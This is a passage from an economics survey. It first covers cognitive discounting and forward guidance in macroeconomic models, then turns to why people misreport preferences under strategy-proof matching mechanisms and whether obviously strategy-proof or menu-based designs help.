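Suppose 90 per cent of the output gap carries over from one quarter to the next, and the new part has a standard deviation of 1 per cent. An economist can conclude from this that ρ is 0.9. If M is 1, each new shock moves output by ten times its own size, so the shocks must have a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent. If M is 0.85, each shock moves output by only 4.3 times its size, so the standard deviation must be 0.235 per cent. Both versions fit the data equally well, however many years of data the economist collects. But a promise to cut the real rate in 20 quarters would have about 25 times as large an effect today if M is 1 as it would if M is 0.85.

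Even if economists knew that M was 0.85, they would not know why. People might shrink expected changes by 15 per cent a quarter, or 15 per cent of planners might stop looking ahead with each further quarter. Doubts about others could have nearly the same effect if households spent more of their income straight away. With γ = 0.8, α = 0.2 and q = 0.25, the weight on next quarter's output is 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, which is also 0.85. If the central bank made its announcements impossible to miss, q and the effective M would rise. The same change might have no effect on people who never plan more than a year ahead. A policy maker who treats M as fixed is therefore open to the Lucas critique.

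### What people believe after an announcement

Surveys can separate explanations that aggregate data cannot, because the explanations disagree about beliefs. Suppose the central bank credibly promises a distant rate cut.

| Explanation | Do people expect the promised rate? | Do they expect the full rise in incomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Income risk with rational expectations | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of common knowledge | They may | No, but they catch up as they learn |
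| Level-k reasoning | Yes | No |
| Cognitive discounting | No, less so for distant dates | No, less so for distant dates |

Farhi and Werning argue that people take in the promised path, since bond yields react strongly to central bank announcements. But yields mainly reflect what traders believe. Gabaix points out that a few rational traders could set bond prices correctly while the households that do almost all the spending remain short-sighted. Pfäuti and Seyrich cite a study by Christopher Roth and colleagues, who told households the Federal Reserve's intended path of interest rates. The households adjusted their expectations by only about half as much as the announcement implied. This is evidence against the idea that households fully accept the promised path, though some may have distrusted the Federal Reserve.

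Individual forecasts offer another test, because people who discount cognitively should each revise their forecasts too little, whereas rational users of noisy information should not. Bordalo and colleagues found that forecasters revised too much for most variables but too little for short-term interest rates, which matter most for forward guidance. The evidence on those rates therefore favours cognitive discounting, at least among professionals.

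The timing of mistakes favours Angeletos and Lian's model, in which people gradually learn what others know, so expectations catch up after an announcement. Studies they cite, by Coibion and Gorodnichenko and by Nathanael Vellekoop and Mirko Wiederholt, find that expectations adjust gradually to economic shocks. Neither Gabaix's m nor Farhi and Werning's k changes as people gain experience, so both models have trouble explaining this adjustment.

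Differences between households could also help distinguish between the explanations. Pfäuti and Seyrich find that expectations underreact to news about the economy in every income group, though slightly less among people with higher incomes. If a shortage of cash were the whole explanation, poor and rich households would have equally accurate expectations, and only their spending would differ. Borrowing limits may still weaken the response of spending, but they cannot explain why forecasts move too little.

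### Models in competition

Economists can also estimate rival models on the same aggregate data, if they make enough assumptions about the shocks to tell the models apart. Gabaix cites two teams that estimated versions of his model and found large departures from rationality. One rival is adaptive learning, in which people re-estimate their forecasting equations as new data arrive. Meggiorini and Milani (2021), in *Behavioral New Keynesian Models*, compare it with cognitive discounting. Farhi and Werning doubt that this kind of learning suits forward guidance, since people know they can learn little about an unusual policy from past data.

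Hirose and Yoo (2026), in *Behavioral Expectations Under Indeterminacy*, used data from Japan's long period of near-zero interest rates to compare rational expectations, cognitive discounting and diagnostic expectations, under which people overestimate the likelihood of whatever the news has made more likely. A version with diagnostic expectations did best, particularly at reproducing how strongly the economy reacted to major shocks. This counts against Gabaix's argument that Japan's mild slump is evidence for cognitive discounting.

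However, Hirose and Yoo studied the case in which expectations can be self-fulfilling. They estimate that self-fulfilling changes in expectations mainly drove Japanese inflation, while technology mainly drove output. Strong enough cognitive discounting rules out such changes, so the comparison seems to leave out the strong discounting that Gabaix used to explain Japan. The comparison also covers the economy's response to many kinds of shocks, and the model that fits those responses best need not be the best at predicting the response to a promise about interest rates.

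### How the choice changes policy

A central bank that wants its promises to work better needs to know why people respond weakly to them. If people doubt that others are listening, the bank should publicise the promise as widely as it can. If they reason only one step ahead, it should also explain what the promise will do to jobs and incomes. Neither measure would help much if people understand the promise but need their savings in case they lose their jobs.

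The reason for the weak response also matters for government spending. In the standard model, when interest rates are stuck at zero, spending announced now but carried out later stimulates the economy more than immediate spending does. Like forward guidance, delayed spending works through a long chain of expectations about what other people will do. Angeletos and Lian conclude that people's doubts about how others will respond are a reason to spend early.

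Pfäuti and Seyrich combine cognitive discounting with households that differ in income and wealth. They wanted a model in which current rate cuts work largely through incomes, as the evidence suggests, but promises of distant cuts have weak effects. It is hard to get both results from a rational model. If a boom mainly benefits people who spend most of what they earn, current rate cuts become more powerful, but so do promises of a future boom. Florin Bilbiie found that a rational model can avoid this problem if the central bank follows a price-level target. Pfäuti and Seyrich's model avoids it without such a policy, because households discount the future boom.

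The same assumptions make supply shocks more inflationary. Suppose productivity falls, and the central bank responds to the resulting inflation by raising the real interest rate by one percentage point for four quarters. With σ = 0.2, rational households that foresee all four quarters immediately cut spending by 0.8 per cent, while households with M = 0.85 cut it by only 0.64 per cent because they discount the later quarters. Spending therefore stays further above what the economy can produce. The extra income goes disproportionately to households with a high MPC, who spend most of it and push inflation up further. In Pfäuti and Seyrich's full model, inflation rises more than twice as much as it would without cognitive discounting and differences between households.

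To keep inflation stable after such a fall in supply, the central bank would have to raise interest rates much more than the standard model suggests. This would increase the cost of government debt and widen consumption inequality, because wealthy households gain more from high interest rates. After a lasting fall in demand, cognitive discounting instead makes the economy more stable. A central bank that judged the model only by its weak response to forward guidance, or only by how it handles demand shocks, would miss the harder choice the bank faces when supply falls.

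## Why do people misreport their preferences when truth-telling is their best strategy?

In the macroeconomic cases, a household's best choice depended on what it expected other people to do. In a strategy-proof mechanism, such as Vickrey's second-price auction, telling the truth is the best strategy whatever others do. Yet many people misreport their preferences, both in the laboratory and when their careers are at stake.

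### Deferred acceptance

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described deferred acceptance in 1962. Versions of it now assign pupils to schools, students to universities and new doctors to hospitals. Each applicant submits a ranked list, and each school has a priority order over applicants. Take three schools with one place each:

- Ada and Ben both prefer North to South and South to West. Cleo prefers South to North and North to West.
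- North's priority order is Cleo, Ben, Ada. South's is Ada, Ben, Cleo. West will take anyone.

A computer then works through the lists:

1. Ada and Ben apply to North, and Cleo applies to South. North keeps Ben for now and rejects Ada. South keeps Cleo for now.
2. Ada applies to South, which keeps her and rejects Cleo.
3. Cleo applies to North, which keeps her and rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to South, which rejects him because Ada has higher priority.
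5. Ben applies to West. Nobody is left without a place, so the assignments become final.

Ada gets South, Ben gets West and Cleo gets North. Applying to North first didn't hurt Ada's chances at South, though she might regret it because North turned her down. South had only accepted Cleo provisionally, and it ignored where Ada had ranked it. Under Boston's old mechanism, acceptances were final in each round, so Cleo would have kept South and Ada would have ended up at West. Ada would then have done better to put South first.

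The general argument starts with the set of schools that would take Ada if she put them first, given everyone else's lists. In this example, the set is South and West. Ada can't add a school to it by changing her list, and deferred acceptance gives her the school in the set that she ranks highest. She doesn't know in advance which schools are in the set, so she should rank all the schools honestly.

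A dishonest list can still be harmless. Only West would take Ben, so he gets West whatever he writes. If he puts West first, Ada and Cleo both get their first choices. If everyone is honest, Ada and Cleo each want the other's place. Swapping would give Ben a fair complaint, because Ada would get a place at North, which he prefers to West and where he has higher priority than she does. Economists call this justified envy, and they call an assignment stable if it has no justified envy and no wasted places. Deferred acceptance produces a stable assignment if everyone is honest.

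### Misreporting in the laboratory

John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported in 1987 that bidders in laboratory second-price auctions tended to bid more than the object was worth to them, and later experiments have found the same. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding higher may seem to improve the chance of winning at no cost. Bidders are slow to learn otherwise from experience because overbidding rarely loses money and the losses are small. Suppose an object is worth 10 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20. A bid of 12 loses money in one auction out of ten, by an average of 1. Overbidding therefore costs an average of 0.10 per auction, compared with an average profit of 2.50 from honest bidding.

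In 2006, Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez published a school choice experiment that became a model for later ones. In it, 36 students competed for 36 places at seven imaginary schools. The experimenters assigned each student's preferences and paid students more for places at schools they were assigned to prefer. The students played once, without knowing the others' preferences. Under deferred acceptance, between 55 and 72 per cent ranked the schools honestly, depending on how the experimenters had set the preferences. Later experiments have found rates from 16 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

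Nearly all the participants in this research were students, although parents usually make the real decisions about schools. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) recruited 324 parents and 216 students in England. Groups of 18 competed for 18 places, and a place at the best school paid £55. Participants knew how many places each school had, how many people had priority over them there and how many had it as their top choice. Only 26 per cent of parents and 22 per cent of students ranked the schools honestly under deferred acceptance.

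Parents and students made different errors. Some participants were guaranteed a place at their best school, for instance because it had four places and only three people were ahead of them. Among these, 4 per cent of parents and 33 per cent of students still put another school first. Parents more often than students misreported in ways that might look clever but could not help them.

### Misreporting when careers are at stake

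Outside the laboratory, researchers can't observe applicants' true preferences, so they look for rankings that almost nobody's true preferences would produce. In Israel, some graduate programmes in psychology offer the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two separately. The scholarship is prestigious and unconditional, and nobody else sees the applicants' lists. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, examined 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in one of these programmes. In 137 of them (19.5 per cent), the applicant either ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The organisers had repeatedly told applicants, in emails and on the website, that a false list could only hurt them.

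The Israeli system was new, but the US system for assigning doctors to hospital residencies has used a form of deferred acceptance for decades. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 medical students just after they had submitted their lists. Seventeen per cent said they had not reported their true preferences, but this probably overstates the amount of misreporting. Only 5 per cent said they did so for strategic reasons. Another 11 per cent gave other reasons, often a partner or a location, and may have taken "true preferences" to mean their purely professional ones.

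Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, avoided this ambiguity by paying 1,714 medical students to take part in an imaginary match. Each student ranked five hospital programmes and received a gift card worth up to $50, depending on their match. The algorithm was the same one to which they had recently submitted their real lists. More than 23 per cent failed to rank the programmes in order of payment.

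Misreporting preferences can cost people thousands of dollars. In Hungary, college applicants who list a programme without a tuition waiver can also list it with one, at no extra charge. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11 per cent of applicants listed a programme only without the waiver. Between 12.3 and 18.7 per cent of these choices changed the result, at an average cost of $6,600.

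### Mistakes that change nothing

Most misreports, like Ben's, don't change which place the applicant gets. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, studied university admissions in the Australian state of Victoria, where many courses were offered both at a full fee of about A$17,000 a year and at a reduced fee of about A$7,000, with no other difference. Applicants could list up to 12 courses. Such a limit can give people a good reason to leave out courses they want, so Artemov and colleagues looked only at applicants who listed fewer than 12. Of the 2,915 who listed a full-fee course that also had a cheaper version, 1,009 left out a cheaper version. Adding it would have changed the result for between 14 and 201 of them, depending on where they would have ranked it.

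| Setting | Misreport | Share who made it | Share of these who lost by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, psychology programmes | funded place ranked below the unfunded one or left out | 19.5% of relevant lists | 2–8% |
| Hungary, colleges | free chance of a tuition waiver passed up | 11% of applicants | 12–19% |
| Victoria, universities | cheaper version of a listed course left out | 35% of relevant applicants | 1–20% |
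| England, parents in the laboratory | any departure from the true order | 74% | 18% |

The field studies count only the mistakes that researchers could detect. The Israeli applicants, for example, may also have misreported which programmes they preferred.

The parents' results suggest that deferred acceptance limits the harm from misreporting even when it doesn't prevent it. Freer and colleagues also tested two mechanisms under which lying can pay off. One adjusts the result of deferred acceptance to reduce its inefficiency, and the other ignores priorities and minimises the sum of the ranks that applicants gave to their assigned schools. Truth-telling was about as common under these mechanisms as under deferred acceptance, at 29 and 23 per cent respectively, but misreporting hurt 27 and 41 per cent of all parents, compared with 13 per cent under deferred acceptance.

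Mistakes that are harmless to applicants can still mislead researchers, who often use ranked lists to estimate what people want. Suppose college A admits applicants with scores above 90, B those above 70 and C those above 50. An applicant with a score of 75 lists B and then C. A researcher who assumes her list is truthful will conclude that she likes A least, though she may have omitted it because she couldn't get in. Popular colleges are the ones that the largest number of applicants can't get into, so this method underestimates their appeal.

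Artemov and colleagues recommend assuming only that the final assignment is stable, meaning that each applicant gets her favourite of the colleges that would have taken her. The applicant's place at B then shows that she prefers B to C, but not how she ranks A. This approach uses less of the data and gives less precise estimates, but harmless omissions do not bias them. In simulations of a policy that favoured disadvantaged applicants, estimates that assumed honest lists understated how much those applicants would gain. Keeping the old lists and changing only the priorities gave even worse predictions because, as the Lucas critique would suggest, applicants list more ambitious colleges once they have a chance of getting in.

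Artemov, Che and He (2023), in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, give the recommended method theoretical support by showing that in a large market almost every applicant may be untruthful while the outcome stays very close to the stable one. Their argument assumes that applicants know roughly where they rank. It does not cover systems such as New York's, where a lottery breaks ties after people apply, so almost no school is certain to reject a given applicant. The survey *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) describes other methods that allow for misreporting, though researchers still often treat submitted lists as truthful.

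### Confusion and distrust

People may misreport because they do not understand that truth-telling is their best strategy. In the Israeli survey of 2014, 18 per cent of respondents said there was a strategic advantage in ranking programmes where they had a better chance, although the question reminded them that there was none. Most of those who said so could not explain why. Among the American medical students, those who did worse on a reasoning test misreported more often, and Australian applicants with lower scores on a general ability test left out more of the cheaper courses.

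The English parents complicate this account. About 88 per cent of them passed a quiz on how the mechanism worked, and people with higher reasoning scores were less honest. But someone can follow every round of deferred acceptance without seeing that honesty is the best strategy. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues measured understanding of that property separately. Participants who understood it well enough followed the best strategy at very high rates. The parents were also similarly honest under three different mechanisms, which suggests that they relied on habits from other kinds of competition, where aiming too high can leave people worse off.

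There is less evidence that people misreport because of distrust. Only three of the Israeli applicants who had misranked a scholarship and answered the 2015 survey blamed misunderstanding or mistrust of the system. Whether the American students misreported was related to whether they trusted hospitals to rank applicants by quality. But honesty is the best strategy under deferred acceptance even if hospitals rank unfairly, so a student who misreports for this reason has also misunderstood the rule. A false list could be justified only if the student suspected that the organisers would not run the algorithm as promised.

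### Pessimism about admission

Applicants misreport more when they expect to be rejected. In Israel, applicants whom no programme would admit were more than twice as likely as others to misrank a scholarship. Weak applicants might also be more easily confused, so Hassidim and colleagues turned to an experiment by Shengwu Li in which chance determined who was weak. Four players ranked four cash prizes, and each received a random priority score from 1 to 10. The computer then went through the players in order of score, highest first, and gave each the remaining prize they had ranked highest. The same person was about three times as likely to misreport with the lowest score as with the highest.

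A Hungarian reform provides similar evidence from the field. In 2012 the government sharply cut the number of tuition waivers in business and economics, law and social sciences. In an early draft, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2018), Shorrer and Sóvágó found that mistakes in these subjects more than quadrupled. Among programmes on the same applicant's list, they also found more mistakes where waivers were harder to get. Applicants from richer families, to whom a waiver matters less, made more of these mistakes than others with similar grades.

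People seem to make mistakes when they expect them to do little harm. In Victoria, where applicants could revise their lists after learning their exam scores, they made more omissions in total but fewer harmful ones. Applicants whose scores were better than their ability tests had predicted made fewer harmful omissions.

However, many applicants are wrong about their chances. If 12.3 to 18.7 per cent of the Hungarian omissions cost $6,600 on average, leaving out a free option cost applicants an average of about $800 to $1,200. Few would knowingly lose that much to shorten a form. Better information may help. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness* describes an experiment in which telling participants both their priority and the number of places reduced justified envy, compared with telling them only their priority, but did not eliminate it.

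Pessimism alone can't explain all of these misreports either. An applicant who is sure she won't get a scholarship has no reason to list the funded place, but she also has no reason to rank it below the unfunded one. In 73 of the 137 Israeli lists, the applicant included both and put the unfunded place first. Applicants who explained such choices mostly said that their chances were slim or that they wanted to improve their chance of admission. The second reason combines pessimism with a misunderstanding of the rule.

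### Avoiding disappointment

Some apparent mistakes may be deliberate. Under expectations-based loss aversion, people compare what they get with what they expected, and a shortfall hurts more than an equally large gain pleases. The list an applicant submits then affects her happiness through both the place she gets and what she expects to get.

Suppose an applicant values a certain place at 60 and a better one at 100, and has a 10 per cent chance of the better one. An honest list gives her 64 on average. If she gets the certain place, she compares it with a 10 per cent chance of something worth 40 more, which is a loss of 4. Suppose that losses count three times as much as gains, so this one feels like 12. If she gets the better place, she compares it with the 90 per cent chance of the other, which is a gain of 36. On average these feelings cost her 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 36, or 7.2, and the honest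 list is worth only 56.8. She does better to leave the better place out and be sure of 60. In general, an honest list is worth

pH + (1 − p)L − (λ − 1) × p(1 − p)(H − L)

where H and L are the values of the two places, p is the chance of the better one and λ is the weight on losses relative to gains. With λ = 3, she should be honest only if her chance is above 50 per cent. Deferred acceptance is not strategy-proof for such a person, because the usual proof assumes that she cares only about the place she gets.

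*Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin, 2022) reanalyses existing experiments in which people chose in a random order. A model with loss aversion fit the data better than one without it, even with no more loss aversion than economists need to explain ordinary caution about risk. This supports loss aversion as an explanation, but it does not show that loss aversion explains the choices better than confusion does, since confusion can also make people give up on good outcomes that are unlikely.

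The explanations make different predictions. A pessimist who understands the rule gives up only chances she believes are negligible, whereas a loss-averse applicant may knowingly give up a substantial one. In the example, she is most reluctant to be honest when her chance is 25 per cent. She should never turn down a guaranteed first choice, because she does not risk disappointment by accepting it. The English parents almost never did so, but a third of the students did, which loss aversion cannot explain. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (Meisner and von Wangenheim, 2022) shows that loss aversion can justify only certain kinds of false list, which gives researchers another way to test it. In the paper's model, students who are more loss-averse or less confident than their peers end up with worse places.

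No single explanation fits all the evidence. Low expectations best explain when people misreport, but confusion is needed to explain why some people turn down guaranteed places or think a false list will improve their chances. It is still uncertain how much loss aversion adds, but the answer affects how economists should measure the harm from misreporting. A Hungarian applicant who left out a waiver because she wrongly thought she had no chance may have lost $6,600. If she left it out to avoid disappointment, she may have lost the same amount, but she got something she wanted in return, and persuading her to list the waiver could have made her worse off.

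## Can a mechanism make the best strategy easy to see?

Many people who misreport their preferences do not see that honesty is their best strategy, so economists have looked for mechanisms that make this easier to see. In an ascending auction, the price rises in steps until only one bidder remains, who pays the price at which the last rival quit. Vickrey pointed out in 1961 that choosing when to quit is equivalent to choosing a sealed bid in a second-price auction, because in both formats whoever would go highest wins and pays the second-highest amount. But when Kagel, Harstad and Levin compared the two formats in 1987, bidders behaved very differently in them. Li (2024) reports in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* that the final price was within one step of the theoretical prediction in 76 per cent of the ascending auctions, but in no more than 20 per cent of the second-price auctions, even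 though bidders had played the second-price format 30 times in a row.

### Obvious dominance

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, traced the gap to the comparisons a bidder has to make. An obviously dominant strategy passes a cruder and more demanding test than a dominant one. Take any other strategy, and find the first point at which the two strategies require different actions. From that point on,

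best possible result of deviating ≤ worst possible result of the strategy

where "possible" covers everything that chance and other people might still do, or might already have done unseen. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone in it has an obviously dominant strategy.

In an ascending auction, a bidder who values an object at 10 does best by staying in until the price reaches 10 and then quitting.

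- At a price of 7, quitting gives her 0 for certain. If she follows the plan, she either wins at a price between 7 and 10 or quits at 10 with nothing. Her worst result is 0, which is as good as quitting now.
- At a price of 10, quitting again gives her 0. If she stays in, she either wins at a price above 10 and loses money, or quits later with nothing. Her best result is 0, so she cannot gain by staying.

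In a sealed-bid second-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 10 makes a single decision, which is how much to bid. If she bids 10, the worst result is losing the auction, which is worth 0. If she bids 11, the best result is winning against rivals who bid almost nothing, which is worth almost 10. Bidding 10 is dominant, but it is not obviously dominant because its worst result is worse than the best result of bidding 11.

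A bid of 10 would also have beaten those weak rivals, at the same price, so the second comparison may seem unfair. But to see this, the bidder has to hold her rivals' bids fixed, compare her two bids, and then do the same for other rival bids. Economists call this contingent reasoning. A bidder who skips it may overbid, as people in laboratory auctions often do.

### What a bidder must understand and trust

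Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person can recognise it as dominant without contingent reasoning. The person in this theorem knows every decision they may face and every result that could follow each choice, but not how those results depend on what others do. Suppose they like A best, then B, then C, then D, and know that "left" leads to A or C and "right" leads to B or D, depending on someone else's choice. In one game, the other person's choice determines whether left and right lead to A and B or to C and D, so left is always better. In another, it determines whether they lead to A and D or to C and B, so right is sometimes better. This person cannot tell the two games apart, and so cannot be sure that left is the best choice.

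In the same way, they would confuse a second-price auction with a third-price auction, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. In both, a bidder either wins at a price no higher than her own bid or pays nothing. But honesty is not dominant in a third-price auction. If the rivals bid 11 and 5, our bidder loses with an honest bid of 10 but wins the object for 5 with a bid of 12. Level-k reasoning can't explain this confusion, because it assumes that people understand the rules and misjudge only each other. Misjudging others does no harm to someone with a dominant strategy.

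Economists usually assume that a designer can commit to every detail of a mechanism. Li's second theorem instead concerns a planner who deals with each person privately and can make only promises that the person could catch the planner breaking. A seller who collects sealed bids can promise that nobody will pay more than their own bid. But the seller can't credibly promise not to invent a rival bid just below the highest one, as Vickrey feared, and a bidder who suspects this has a reason to bid less than 10. Li proved that such a planner can carry out a rule exactly when the rule has an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. In an ascending auction, our bidder should stay in until 10 even if some of her rivals are imaginary. The seller may still cheat her by pushing up the price, but she could not do better by quitting earlier.

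Participants sometimes have good reason for distrust. Li recalls that the US residency match once claimed that its algorithm made honesty the best policy for medical students, which was false at the time, and that Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auctions.

The US Federal Communications Commission faced a harder problem of trust in its 2017 auction of $19.8 billion of radio spectrum rights. In one part, it offered each television station a price for its broadcasting rights and kept lowering the offer until the station refused or the commission bought the rights. Complicated software determined which stations could stay on air without interfering with each other. Most stations could not have checked its calculations, but they did not need to, because a station should accept each offer that exceeds what its rights are worth to it, however the commission calculates the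 next one.

Li also proved that when money can change hands and each person either receives something or does not, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism essentially follows this pattern. Each person chooses between a fixed result, such as leaving with nothing, and an alternative whose price can only get worse.

### Li's experiment

Li tested the theory at Ohio State University by comparing three pairs of mechanisms. In each pair, standard theory predicts the same results for both mechanisms, but only one is obviously strategy-proof. The 144 participants played in 36 groups of four.

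The first pair was the second-price and ascending auctions. The second pair added a random mark-up of up to $3 to the price, so that neither format would be familiar. The third pair used the game with four cash prizes in which players misreported most when their priority was low. In the sealed version, a computer chose for them from their ranked lists. In the obviously strategy-proof version, players took turns picking one of the remaining prizes. Groups played ten rounds of each format they faced and saw the results after every round.

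| Pair and measure of error | Rounds | Strategy-proof only | Obviously strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auctions, average gap from the predicted price | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auctions with mark-up, average gap before the mark-up | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Cash prizes, games without the predicted result | 1–5 | 43% | 8% |
| | 6–10 | 29% | 7% |

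These errors are large, since a winning bidder in the ordinary auctions would have earned only about $4 on average if everyone had bid honestly. The mistakes with the cash prizes are more surprising, because players knew exactly what each prize was worth. The most common mistake was to rank the second-best prize first. Li later repeated this part with 404 new participants, who played only once for prizes of up to $15. This time, 40 per cent of the sealed games and 8 per cent of the others did not end in the predicted result.

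Failures of contingent reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Dreyfuss and colleagues, and Meisner and von Wangenheim, argue that loss aversion could produce the gap in the prize games. A player who submits a list may give up on the best prize to avoid disappointment, but a player who picks from the remaining prizes knows what she will get.

### How much of the improvement comes from feedback?

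The ascending auction differs from the second-price auction in more than one way. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, describe an experiment in which they separated three changes by adding formats in between:

1. Bidders submit sealed bids as usual, then watch a clock price rise while the computer drops them out at their bids.
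2. Bidders decide live, as the clock rises, when to quit.
3. Bidders also see how many rivals are still in.

Only the second change, live bidding, makes honest bidding an obviously dominant strategy. If Li's theory explained the improvement, live bidding should account for most of it. After the first three rounds, however, it accounted for about 12 per cent of the reduction in errors, an amount that could be due to chance. Merely watching the clock accounted for about half, and seeing rivals drop out live for almost 40 per cent.

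Bidders in every format at first bid too little. In the plain second-price auction they then learned to bid too much, and by the end about 40 per cent of bids exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1. With a clock, even one that bidders watched only after bidding, the share stayed below 20 per cent. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people discover a dominant strategy from feedback rather than by looking for it, and that how an organiser presents the feedback matters as much as its content. Li instead sees the result as a sign that people bid more honestly in a second-price auction when it is presented in a way that shows its equivalence to an ascending auction.

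Live bidding did help in the first round, when the average error was €6 to €10, compared with €12 to €15 without it. This could matter in school choice, where most families take part only once, but the advantage may just reflect people's greater familiarity with ascending auctions. In auctions with a random mark-up, which would have been unfamiliar to everyone, live bidding gave no advantage even at the start, although by then the participants had practised on ten ordinary auctions. However, learning from earlier rounds can't explain the results of Li's prize games, because they were one-off.

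### Looking several moves ahead

An obviously dominant strategy can also be very hard to find. If White can force a win from some position in chess, the winning strategy is obviously dominant from there, because its worst result is a win and no deviation can do better. Real players often miss such wins. Similarly, giving the right answers is an obviously dominant strategy in every multiple-choice mathematics quiz, however hard the questions are. Li acknowledged that the definition of obvious dominance leaves out the difficulty of searching through many future moves.

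*A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) therefore grades mechanisms by how many of their own future moves people have to plan. Beyond this horizon, a person has to allow for anything, including her own mistakes.

- With an unlimited horizon, the standard is the same as obvious strategy-proofness.
- With a horizon of one move, a mechanism is "one-step simple". The ascending auction meets this standard. At a price of 7, our bidder can plan to stay in now and quit at the next price, which can't leave her worse off than quitting at once. She can repeat this argument at every price up to 10, without ever having planned that far ahead.
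- With no planning at all, a mechanism is "strongly obviously strategy-proof". A shop that sells at a posted price meets this standard, since a buyer who values an object at 10 and sees a price of 8 should just buy it. The ascending auction does not, because a bidder who can't rely on herself to quit might end up paying more than 10.

The strictest standard also protects people whose preferences change over time, such as the present-biased households that plan to save and never do. But simplicity limits what a designer can achieve. Suppose a seller posts a price of 8 and approaches a buyer who values the object at 9 before one who values it at 12. The first buyer takes it, whereas an ascending auction would have given it to the second. For single-object auctions, however, every rule that meets obvious strategy-proofness can also meet the stronger standard of one-step simplicity.

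In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) tested a one-step simple mechanism outside auctions. Their 160 participants played in pairs to divide 20 units, as two teaching assistants might divide 20 hours of tutoring. Each participant had an ideal amount and lost one point for every unit they received above or below it. Under the target rule, both get 10 if both want more than 10 or both want less. Otherwise, the person whose ideal is closer to 10 gets that ideal amount, and the other gets the rest. With ideals of 5 and 17, for example, the split is 5 and 15.

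Brown and colleagues tried four ways of reaching this split:

| Mechanism | Pairs that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Both report their ideals at the same time | 49% |
| Both start at 10 and move one unit at a time until either stops (obviously strategy-proof) | 44% |
| One reports first, and the other sees the report before answering | 54% |
| Both report at the same time, but see each other's tentative reports and can change their own until a deadline | 74% |

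The step-by-step mechanism did no better than simultaneous reports. Participants made the right choice at each step more often than in any other mechanism, but they had to make it several times. If two people each choose correctly 95 per cent of the time, both will get through five steps without a mistake only 60 per cent of the time. With simultaneous reports, some mistakes also have no effect on what a person gets. When one person reports 5, the other gets 15 by reporting any number from 15 to 20.

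The mechanism with tentative reports has the same dominant strategy as the one with plain simultaneous reports and is not obviously strategy-proof. Its success fits the finding that feedback helps bidders more than live bidding does. The comparison with the step-by-step mechanism is less reliable, because Brown and colleagues ran the step-by-step sessions in 2021 and all the others in 2017.

### Why stable matching has no obvious version

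School choice raises a more basic difficulty. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, proved that with at least three participants on each side, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee a stable assignment for every set of priorities. Take three schools with one place each and these priority orders:

- North: Ada, Ben, Cleo
- South: Ben, Cleo, Ada
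- West: Cleo, Ada, Ben

We can limit each pupil to two possible lists, because a mechanism that is obviously strategy-proof for all lists remains so when some are ruled out. Ada's list is either South–North–West or West–South–North. Ben's is North–West–South or West–South–North, and Cleo's is South–North–West or North–West–South. One pupil must be the first to reveal which list is theirs. The case is symmetrical, so suppose Ada goes first and truly prefers South, then North, then West.

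If Ada is honest, Ben may put West first and Cleo may put South first. South prefers Cleo, so Ada gets North, her second choice. If Ada lies and puts West first, Ben and Cleo may both put North first. North keeps Ben and rejects Cleo, who then takes West from Ada, so Ada gets South, her first choice. The best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty, so honesty is not obviously dominant.

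Ada has no reason to lie. In the first case the lie would have put her in West, and in the second she would have got into South by being honest. But she can see this only by comparing her lists case by case, and under any arrangement of the questions, at least one of the three pupils must make this kind of comparison.

The problem disappears when the schools' priorities are similar enough. If all the schools rank pupils by the same exam, the organisers can let pupils choose in order of their scores. When priorities are random and the market is large, the impossibility almost certainly applies. Li proved a similar result for top trading cycles, a procedure in which people exchange items they already hold.

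### Describing a mechanism by its menu

Ashlagi and Gonczarowski suggested that no other description of deferred acceptance might make the case for honesty more apparent. Yannai Gonczarowski later looked for one anyway, with Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas. Their "menu descriptions", which they set out in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022), have two steps:

1. Use only the other participants' reports to work out which results this person could get. This is the person's menu.
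2. Give the person whichever item on the menu they ranked highest.

In deferred acceptance, Ada's menu is every school that would admit her if she ranked it first, and the same argument for honesty applies to any menu. In a second-price auction where the highest rival bid is 7, the menu is "the object for 7, or nothing". Every strategy-proof mechanism has a menu description, though the calculation in the first step can be cumbersome.

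Gonczarowski and colleagues tested the idea on 542 people, some of them Cornell students and the rest recruited online. Each participant competed with three computer players for four prizes. Everyone faced the same mechanism, but the researchers explained it in five ways, without advising anyone how to rank the prizes. After ten rounds, participants answered 18 questions about whether a different ranking could have helped them.

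| What participants learned | Average test score | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| The two menu steps, without the calculation | 71% | 59% |
| A textbook definition of strategy-proofness in plain language | 62% | 53% |
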